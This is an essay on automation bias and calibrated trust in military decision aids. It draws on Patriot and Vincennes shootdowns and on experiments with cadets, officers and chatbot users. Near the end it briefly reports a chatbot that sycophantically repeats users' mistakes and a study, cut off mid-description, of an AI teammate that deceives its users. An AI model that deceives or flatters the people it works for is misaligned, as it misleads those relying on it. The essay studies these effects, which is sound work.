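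### Two in eleven

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the campaign. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, count nine successes against ballistic missiles and two hits on friendly aircraft, in which three airmen died. The Army regarded the 18% rate of friendly fire as unacceptable.

That percentage is a weak guide to the system's reliability. If every engagement had carried the same risk, independently of the others, two in 11 would be compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 52%. The figure also counts only the occasions on which Patriot fired, leaving out the friendly aircraft that the batteries tracked and correctly left alone, so it does not measure how dangerous it was to fly past a battery.

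The nine successes also complicate the case against the training. Those crews were right to trust the system, and they had presumably taken much the same courses as the crews in the shootdowns. Investigators examined what the crews in the shootdowns had learned because the outcome was terrible. A fair test of the training would also have to include an estimate of how many of the nine missiles more sceptical crews would have missed.

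### What was wrong with the training

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried that operators did not take in what their displays showed and had an "absolute trust in automation". He wanted the laboratory to explain how his branch had reached the point where the shootdowns could happen, rather than reconstruct them again.

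Hawley summarises the laboratory's explanation, which starts years before the war. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The Army did not fully fix these faults or cover them in training. Crews instead learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions.

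The crews' trust in their systems was poorly calibrated partly because nobody had told them about known faults. Telling them would have taken little effort and required no new theory of learning.

The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement. Drills suit a task that has the same steps each time, such as setting up a launcher, but are less suitable for an air battle, where a crew must first work out what is happening. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called for "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

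Surprises can also turn into drills. Hawley and Mares estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, who recognise it and play to win. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, add that instructors who insert the failures of 2003 may teach crews to handle only those failures. They want trainees to treat each failure as an example of a wider class. This supports the case for varying seeded failures, although they based their advice on earlier research and their own observation of training, and did not test it on Patriot crews.

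### Routine and adaptive expertise

Hawley and Mares divide what a crew needs to learn into routine and adaptive expertise. Routine expertise is the ability to handle situations in which things are as they appear, for example to identify an ordinary missile attack, follow the procedure and fire in time. Adaptive expertise is the ability to notice that a situation no longer fits the procedure and to work out what to do instead. The tactical director needed adaptive expertise when his display showed a ballistic missile that no one had launched.

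Adaptive expertise builds on routine expertise, because someone who doesn't know what a normal track looks like will not spot an odd one. Hawley and Mares recommend increasingly unfamiliar scenarios, with an expert immediately explaining why each decision was right or wrong. They also recommend that crews train together.

Their account relies on research by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that experts under time pressure rarely compare options. They recognise a pattern from earlier experience and take the action that fits it. This explains how a good crew can be fast, but an enemy might exploit it with a deception that looks like a familiar pattern, and the most experienced officer may be the quickest to be fooled. The adviser on the Vincennes was a highly qualified officer who had served on the ship for five years.

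One Patriot battalion had a certification programme of 12 "tables", or groups of tasks of increasing difficulty. Hawley and Mares considered it an excellent basis for this kind of training.

| Tables | Who is certified | Deadline after joining the unit | Final standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–IV | Individual soldiers | 90 days | Low-intensity air battle |
| V–VIII | Crews | 180 days | Medium-intensity air battle |
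| IX–XII | Crews | 270 days | High-intensity air battle |

Crews could join operations after Table VIII, which people in the branch described to the researchers as a learner's permit. The standards rise with the intensity of the battle, but none of the standards requires a crew to catch the system's mistakes. A crew could presumably pass all 12 tables by being fast and accurate with a Patriot that always worked.

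Hawley and Mares also thought the programme too short. They cited an estimate by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. Even if soldiers practised for 40 hours a week, 270 days would give them only about 1,500 hours.

Hawley and colleagues found that an American officer could qualify to control Patriot engagements after about eight months, and an enlisted soldier after about nine. Qualifying took at least 31 months in Israel, which also operates Patriot, and 28 to 40 months for American air traffic controllers. The comparison is suggestive, but Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the longer courses are the right length, and they give no figures to show that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes. Norman's estimate is general, and other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours. Longer training in rote drills would not have addressed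 the board's main complaint.

### The train-up of 2005–06

From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, the laboratory's researchers watched a unit train to test new Patriot software, which the Army had written to correct many of the faults that had contributed to the shootdowns. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives.

Hawley lists several reasons. The organisers concentrated on holding the events and paid too little attention to what the soldiers could do afterwards. They did not focus enough on fighting the air battle, the unit's main task in the test. Their standards were inadequate, their teaching methods were unsuitable, and the reviews after each exercise gave soldiers too little useful feedback.

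In the test that followed, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft. Conditions that lead to these shootdowns, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still far too common. The Army's evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not prepare operators for the demands of the new version.

It is hard to say how much of this to blame on the training, because the crews were also using new software and a new command arrangement, and either could have caused errors. Hawley himself warns that such a test is a bad measure of the equipment when crews are poorly prepared. By the same reasoning, changing equipment makes it a bad measure of training. The researchers were also reporting that reforms they had recommended had not been made. Much of the detailed public evidence about Patriot training comes from this small group, which quotes board reports that remain classified.

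By 2017, Hawley reports, the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right, added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, and taught trainees to query the system's classifications. It had not substantially lengthened the training, and similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

Hawley and Mares urged the Army to adopt three conclusions from the Navy's research. First, good decisions depend on understanding the situation, which marginally skilled operators can't do however good their equipment is. Second, crews need to practice adapting as well as following procedures. Third, they need to train as teams, because individually competent people don't automatically work well together.

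Patriot had a much smaller team to train than Aegis. Two people in a van controlled each battery's engagements, while an Aegis cruiser had a combat information centre full of specialists. The Army recognised the difference, and its 2006 test included a new battalion-level coordination centre, similar in concept to the one on Aegis ships, to give Patriot crews a fuller picture before they fired.

The Vincennes case, however, is a warning against relying on the number of people who agree. Three other people supported the report that the airliner was descending, but Crowe's review of the inquiry noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. The officer who should have coordinated the ship's air defence was inexperienced and had become little more than a console operator. The sailor with the wrong altitude filled the gap, and everyone accepted his reports. A second person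 improves a decision only by going back to the data, because repeating a colleague's report raises confidence without adding evidence, as a second sensor does when it reads the same spoofed feed.

Time also limits what the Army can borrow. The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, which was enough for someone to check a read-out. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had less than ten seconds, and a larger team might not have had time to discuss the decision. When decisions are that fast, commanders exercise useful judgement earlier, when they choose the operating mode and the rules for firing.

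Patriot crews needed to question the system's classification, while the Vincennes crew needed to consult data the system already had. Both would have benefited from asking where a claim came from. The "F-14" identification on the Vincennes came from one sailor's reading of a separate device, and the identification of the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile came from a single radar.

The Navy clearly did more research than the Army, but this does not prove that its crews became better supervisors. Hawley and Mares recommend the Navy's methods because of the research behind them, and do not compare the error rates of Aegis and Patriot crews.

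### When a crew expects deception

None of these accidents involved an enemy deceiving the system. Interference created the false missile, and the military code that the Vincennes picked up probably came from a parked aircraft. So these accidents cannot show how a crew would cope with an opponent who chooses when the system fails and adjusts to the crew's response.

The Vincennes case shows what can happen when a crew has good reason to expect deception. Fogarty found that Iranian military aircraft had sent civilian codes and at times followed commercial air routes. An F-14 could also fly with its radar off. The captain therefore could not treat a civilian code, a commercial route or radar silence as proof that the plane was harmless, because a disguised fighter might show any of these signs.

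His recent experience may have pushed him further towards that conclusion. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, even though more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week. The ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so the record of challenges made airliners seem far rarer than they were.

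An exercise that teaches officers only that any signal may be false could reproduce this problem. Officers also need to know which evidence is hard to fake, or at least which evidence would look different if the aircraft were hostile. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs of harmless intent, and the correct altitude was on the consoles. He proposed that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with civilian codes, close to others simulating an attack. Crews would then have to practise holding fire as well as firing.

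## Experiments and surveys on how far officers trust AI advice

Experiments can measure how often officers follow bad advice or reject good advice, because researchers decide when the advice will be wrong and record how people respond. Accident investigations start from a disaster, so they miss the mistakes that caused no serious harm. Surveys are easier to run than experiments, but they record what officers say about AI, which may differ from how they use it.

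### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults the simplified military task of telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones with an adviser's help. They recruited about 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia.

Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then had either 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten test pictures. A careful viewer could still work out the answer in the five easier pictures, while something completely covered one of the three features in the five harder ones.

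In eight of the nine conditions, the participant gave an answer and then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers said the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. They chose at random whether the advice was right. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it. In the ninth condition, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

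Recording people's answers before they see the advice is the best feature of this design, because it shows what the advice changed. If people saw the advice first, nobody could tell whether they had followed it or would have given the same answer anyway.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's AI background, which combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a little more background and 16% for those with the most. They attribute the peak among people with a little background to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, beginners are wary of AI and experts know when to question it.

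If that is right, a short introductory course could make officers more prone to automation bias than no course. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the experiment compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone as they learned about AI. Few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

The 20%, 25% and 16% figures for changed answers include both people who corrected a mistake on good advice and people whom bad advice misled. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This supports the idea that people who know a lot about AI use it more selectively, but it doesn't show that a little knowledge does harm.

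The participants also did little better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to accept advice from a system that has passed extensive tests. The advice was right only about half the time, no better than guessing, but participants could not have found this out because they received no feedback after the practice pictures.

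### The West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

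The main analysis covers AI advice on the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice. Cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one in 3.9% of these trials, and the public in 9.0%. In a second analysis, adjusted for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The two pairs of figures differ mainly because they have different denominators. The first analysis appears to include every trial that showed an easier picture with AI advice, right or wrong, because its trial numbers match what the design would produce in that case. In about half of those trials the advice was right, so nobody could make the error of following wrong advice. The second analysis leaves those trials out.

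| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changes to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Adjusted estimate for wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The higher pair of rates is the better guide to what happens when an aid is wrong. Cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12, and the public more than one time in six. The cadets' rate is imprecise because it is based on only 20 errors (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%). The public's interval is 15.0% to 21.3%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

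Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protected cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion.

That conclusion is doubtful. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 of 516 trials. If only about 258 of the 516 had correct advice, cadets would have rejected it 89% of the time, which is hard to believe. More likely, the analysis counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly and then got the same answer from the AI would have had nothing to change, and so would have been counted as averse.

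A rough correction is possible. Suppose first answers were as accurate as in practice, when cadets got 77% right and the public 52%. Then about 60 of the cadets' 258 first answers were wrong and the AI offered to correct them. Cadets turned down about half of these corrections, while the public turned down about four-fifths. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption, since the practice pictures had no time limit, but it suggests that cadets may have been less averse to good advice as well as less prone to follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues themselves warn that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. (They also cite the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, although Aegis had not identified the type of aircraft.)

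Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing tests. The public changed 11.7% and 11.4%, respectively. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference to either group. Overall switching is about twice as high in the article's summary statistics, so the ratio between the two testing conditions is safer to rely on than the levels.

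Using a test record this way is sensible and part of what calibrated trust requires. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right.

### Did education make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching probably explains the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. All cadets receive some instruction in AI and in military decision-making, and the academy made humans and machines its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, goes further than the research, because the researchers did not train anyone.

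Cadets scored much higher than the public on AI background, at 0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this does not appear to explain why they made fewer errors. Background did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap in errors between cadets and the public remained after the researchers adjusted for background. The background score covers such things as programming experience and knowing whether a translation website uses AI. A course on weighing evidence could make someone a better supervisor without raising this score, so the result counts against technical knowledge as the explanation more than against education in general.

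Skill at the task is a strong alternative explanation. A cadet who can see that the tail is the wrong shape needs little advice. The adjusted analysis included practice scores and found no effect, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill. Someone who can identify 77% of the aircraft has about a one in three chance of getting three or fewer right, while someone who is guessing has nearly a one in five chance of getting at least four. Adjusting for practice scores therefore leaves much of the real difference in skill unaccounted for.

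Cadets may also have tried harder than the public, because their own course director had invited them, while polling companies had recruited the public. People who look closely at the pictures will do better during practice and be harder to mislead afterwards, whatever they know about AI.

The public took its survey in 2022 and the cadets took theirs in 2025, by which time ChatGPT had been available for more than two years and many people had seen a chatbot make things up. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer but less convincing for deciding whether to believe an AI.

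West Point also selects its students, and they choose to apply. The cadets were American and 72% male, while the comparison group came from nine countries and was 43% male. It would be better to compare the cadets with students at a selective American university in the same year, or to compare new cadets with those about to graduate. Experiments that assign training at random would be better still.

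Even if the teaching works, most officers have not had it. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### What senior officers say they trust

No comparable experiment has measured how senior officers use advice, but Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, has asked them what they would trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports his October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services will draw many of their generals and admirals. Nearly 100 officers gave usable responses, according to *Trust but verify*, his shorter account published by the Modern War Institute.

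Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system that the US Army might use in a large war against an equally capable enemy. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the system's precision, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilians it killed. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate the effect of each one from more than 800 ratings.

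| Feature of the system | Compared with | Change in trust (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Use for intelligence collection | Use for strikes | +0.07 |

Officers therefore did not automatically trust everything the machine could do. They were also fairly consistent, giving the same rating 87% of the time when Lushenko repeated a scenario.

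The results are harder to apply to decision aids. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will perform reliably. Yet civilian deaths affected officers' trust nearly three times as much as precision did, and regulation affected it almost as much as precision. Some officers were probably rating whether using the system was acceptable, as well as whether it would work.

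The descriptions also gave officers the system's precision. An officer using such a system in the field has to estimate its precision, which an enemy may have just changed. A survey of this kind can show that officers would trust an accurate system more than an inaccurate one, but not whether they would notice an accurate system becoming inaccurate. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis.

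In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities, and collected more than 4,000 ratings. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept a system that made more false identifications, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission. The Modern War Institute article gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

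The ROTC cadets were more trusting than colonels but not necessarily naive, because weaker evidence can be enough when missing a real threat would do great harm. This finding is consistent with the West Point result, which compared cadets with civilians and found the cadets less easily misled. No study has given cadets and colonels the same aircraft task.

### Approving of a system without trusting it

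In his other experiment at the war colleges, Lushenko asked officers separately how far they trusted a system and how far they supported its use. He divided them into five groups (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). Four read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a description that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight.

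Officers' trust and support were both lowest for AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Trust was 18.8% lower than in the fifth group, and support was 18.3% lower. Officers supported AI that made battlefield decisions under machine oversight more than any of the other three uses, and significantly more than they trusted it. If the number of respondents was close to the 100 in the companion survey, each group had only about 20 officers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

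Lushenko calls this combination a "trust paradox", but it need not be irrational. Officers can doubt that a system will perform well and still judge that having it is better than the alternatives. A commander might approve a detector that often mistakes lorries for tanks because it searches far more ground than the staff could, as long as someone checks each detection. Another might approve it because an enemy has something similar.

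Officers may also support a system because their superiors do. In Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast, Lushenko says that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust". He attributes this to military leaders' belief that AI will be decisive. This kind of support is more worrying for supervision, because an officer who feels unable to object to a system may also feel unable to switch it off.

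Students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course, surveyed in 2023 and 2025 for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks provided that a person stayed involved in the decisions. Because the surveys measured attitudes, they cannot show whether that person would catch the AI's mistakes.

### Cognitive surrender

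Another recent study of reliance, Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), tested civilians who used a chatbot. It reports three experiments run at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, with 1,372 participants in total. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own.

Participants solved seven puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Participants could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short, confident explanation.

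The first experiment involved 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot. The rest consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was correct and 79.8% if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

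Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among those who received more wrong answers.

Following the chatbot may have been reasonable, since people working alone were wrong more often than it was. Across both kinds of puzzle, people with access to it averaged about 51% correct, slightly better than the 46% for those without. They also chose when to consult it and may have done so mostly when they were stuck. The experiments did not record how people reached their answers, so someone who struggled with a puzzle before accepting the chatbot's answer counts the same as someone who copied it at once. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that users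 relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, but Shaw and Nave did not measure whether users knew this.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles but did not clearly make them more likely to follow the chatbot. They followed 72.3% of its wrong answers under time pressure and 74.6% without it. Time pressure mainly affected what people answered after rejecting a wrong answer. Across the three experiments, they corrected 6.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers under time pressure and about 18% without it. Under time pressure, they more often replaced a wrong answer with another wrong answer, and an officer who overrides an aid in a hurry could do the same.

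The third experiment is the most useful for instructors. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants who received neither payment nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they had not simply become suspicious of all its advice.

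Participants received payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which helped. Even with both, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Feedback is much easier to provide in a classroom than in a war, where an officer may never learn whether the vehicle was a tank.

### Stated trust and measured reliance

People's stated trust in AI can be a poor predictor of how they use it. On a general scale of trust in AI, the West Point cadets scored 0.61 and the public 0.59, yet the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often. Within each group, trust did not predict who would be misled.

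In the Wharton experiments, people who reported more trust consulted the chatbot more often and were much more likely to follow its wrong answers. The West Point result may differ partly because of the questions used. The West Point scale measured whether cadets found AI exciting or sinister and whether they thought organisations use it unethically. A cadet could find AI sinister and still think it good at recognising aircraft. Both groups of researchers also asked about trust after the task, so the Wharton participants may have reported high trust partly because they had just relied on the chatbot.

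In the West Point survey, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than people, by 7 percentage points, while the public leaned toward agreement by 27 points. The cadets were still more enthusiastic about AI overall, but a specific belief like this seems closer to calibrated trust than general enthusiasm does. Kahn and colleagues combined the answers into one score, so they do not show whether this belief on its own predicted fewer errors.

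A school that wants to know how its students rely on an aid should therefore watch them use one. It would need to give them both right and wrong advice, record their judgement before and after receiving it, and count separately the cases where they already agreed with it. A questionnaire at the end of a course would mostly show whether students had come to like AI.

### Errors that an enemy chooses

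In all these experiments the researchers distributed the errors at random. An enemy would choose them, probably picking cases that are hard to check. The nearest equivalent in the aircraft task is the harder pictures, with one feature hidden. After AI advice, people in the nine-country sample changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often on these pictures. Kahn and colleagues left them out of their measure of automation bias because participants could not verify the advice, so the cadets' low error rate applies to mistakes they could have caught by looking.

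An enemy might also hide a target so that the aid reports nothing. The aircraft experiment could not measure the resulting errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider.

Cadets relied on the well-tested adviser almost twice as much as on the other. Because spoofing an aid doesn't change its test record, they might be slower to doubt a well-tested aid during an attack. None of the experiments included a warning that someone might be interfering with the advice, so it is unknown whether such a warning would lead people to check the right cases or just make them doubt all of them.

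## Experiments on whether training improves supervision

Psychologists were already testing warnings about automation bias, which take only a few minutes to give, in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes experiments in which students did a simplified flying task. They steered with a joystick, watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. An automated aid announced most of these events. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

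In the first experiment, half of the 80 students had the aid. They responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without it. But when the aid failed to announce six events, the students using it missed an average of 2.4 of them, while the unaided students missed 0.2. The aided students also followed an average of 3.9 of the aid's six wrong instructions. They estimated that the aid caught 81% of events when it actually caught 94%, so a low opinion of an aid is evidently not enough to make people check it.

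The second experiment varied the training. Skitka had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs. One group was told that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and a second group was told that they had to. A third group also had to check it, and learned what errors of omission and commission are and how to avoid them. Half the students in each group saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

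Only the explanation made students less likely to follow wrong instructions. Students who had it followed 2.6 of six (43%), compared with 3.3 for those simply ordered to check and 3.8 for those told they could check. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second person made a difference, and nothing reduced errors of omission. Skitka's results for this experiment cover only the two kinds of error, so they do not show whether the explanation also made students reject more of the aid's good instructions.

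The result for pairs suggests that a larger crew may not catch more mistakes. The second student had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch the displays, but real crew members have other work too. The pairs had never worked together before, so a practised crew might do better. Skitka reports that pairs of pilots in a NASA simulator also showed automation bias, but that study had no lone pilots for comparison.

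Holding people accountable for their decisions also gave disappointing results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline-type pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing signs of trouble that had not been there, much as the Vincennes crew misremembered the airliner's altitude.

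*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, states a widely drawn conclusion from this early research, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is right if "prevented" means eliminated, but Skitka's explanation still cut errors of commission by about a third. That reduction would be worthwhile for an air-defence crew if it did not also lead them to miss many correct engagements.

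### Meeting failures instead of hearing about them

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared warning people that an aid could fail with letting them experience its failures. They recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students first learned to do this work by hand. On a second day, they practised with the aid after being warned that it could fail.

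The aid worked perfectly during practice for half of the students. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute period how well they had detected the faults. Both groups then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

The first fault that the aid missed was overlooked by 80% of the students who had only been warned, but by only 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms during practice. Three faults later the aid missed another, and the rates were 22% and 18%. The warned students had learned from a single failure what the others had learned in practice. The training therefore helped almost entirely with the first failure, which is a strong reason to let officers experience their first failure in a classroom.

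Students who had experienced missed alarms learned to watch the system when the aid reported nothing, but not to check its diagnoses. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that found the opposite pattern. False diagnoses during practice made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch more closely when the aid reported nothing.

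There was already a statistical case for including seeded failures in training, and this result supports varying them as well. An analyst who has practised catching false yellow boxes in Maven may still skip imagery in which the software has drawn no boxes. The result also weakens the concern that seeded failures teach algorithm aversion, because a high failure rate in practice did not make students suspicious of the aid's other function. But the experiment did not count correct diagnoses that students rejected, so it does not settle whether seeded failures cause aversion.

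About a fifth of those who accepted the false diagnosis had first looked at all the information needed to disprove it, which is strong automation bias. Something similar may have happened in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, in which people used an aid that was right 80% of the time. When the aid was wrong, they took longer to decide and were still less accurate. Perhaps some of them sensed a problem but could not resolve it. Accuracy fell more in one genetic group than in the other, so the same course may not suit everyone equally.

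Instructors can also tell officers which way an aid tends to err. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested this on about 70 people who used a target-recognition aid. One version of the aid raised few false alarms and another raised many. The information affected how readily people reported a target, but did not make them better at telling targets from other objects. They averaged 81% and 82% accuracy with the two versions and 84% in their second session without any aid, so practice at the task helped them at least as much as the aid did.

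### Lessons about AI

In more recent studies, researchers have taught people about language models. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong. Nineteen pupils had first spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The other 17 had read only a general introduction.

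| | Read about ChatGPT's limits | Read an introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Correct answers rejected | 37% | 19% |

The difference in accepted wrong answers could easily be chance, since with so few pupils the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The increase in rejected correct answers is less likely to be chance. The text may have caused algorithm aversion without reducing automation bias, although a sample this small could exaggerate the effect. Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones, so slowing people down may not improve their judgement.

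Longer lessons look more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), younger pupils attended a two-hour workshop before using a language model on science problems. AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* reports that the 76 pupils who attended asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the 40 who did not, and judged more accurately whether the model's answers were right. More accurate judgement is better than general suspicion because it should help with good answers as well as bad ones. The study measured only short-term effects.

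What users type can also make a chatbot's advice worse. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items by their value for survival, first alone and then with a chatbot. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and this one partly repeated people's mistaken rankings. A lesson on how to write requests reduced the direct copying, but users' errors still got into the advice. A staff officer who wants a second opinion from a language model should probably leave their own opinion out of the request.

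### Checks built into the task

A popular remedy for over-reliance is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists this method among those researchers have tried, along with delaying the advice and displaying the AI's certainty, and describes the results as complex. The West Point experiment can't show whether deciding first helps, because everyone who received advice had to do it.

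Explanations alone are a poor safeguard. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect suggestions more, while showing sources discouraged them from accepting incorrect suggestions without reducing their reliance on correct ones. For an officer, the source would be the original photograph or intercepted message.

Paying people for good performance improves their answers only a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Payment raised the accuracy of people with access to the AI from 9% to 16%, while people without AI got 27% right. Some who asked the AI would have answered correctly without it. Payment combined with immediate feedback had a larger effect in the Wharton experiments,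 which suggests that the feedback was important, though the tasks and the models' error rates differed.

Feedback may also reduce algorithm aversion. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* summarises experiments in which people who had worked with an aid came to use it too little, even when it performed better than they did. Continuous feedback comparing their performance with the aid's eliminated this underuse. Of these methods, feedback and access to sources have the best evidence of helping people reject bad advice while still accepting good advice, but an enemy can interfere with both methods.

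### When the AI teammate turns hostile

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an AI assistant starts to deceive its users. The US Army helped pay for the research. Twenty-five teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions. In each round, team members saw one another's answers and the AI's, discussed them, and divided points among themselves and the AI according to whom they believed. The team scored the points it had placed on correct answers, and then learned which answer was right.

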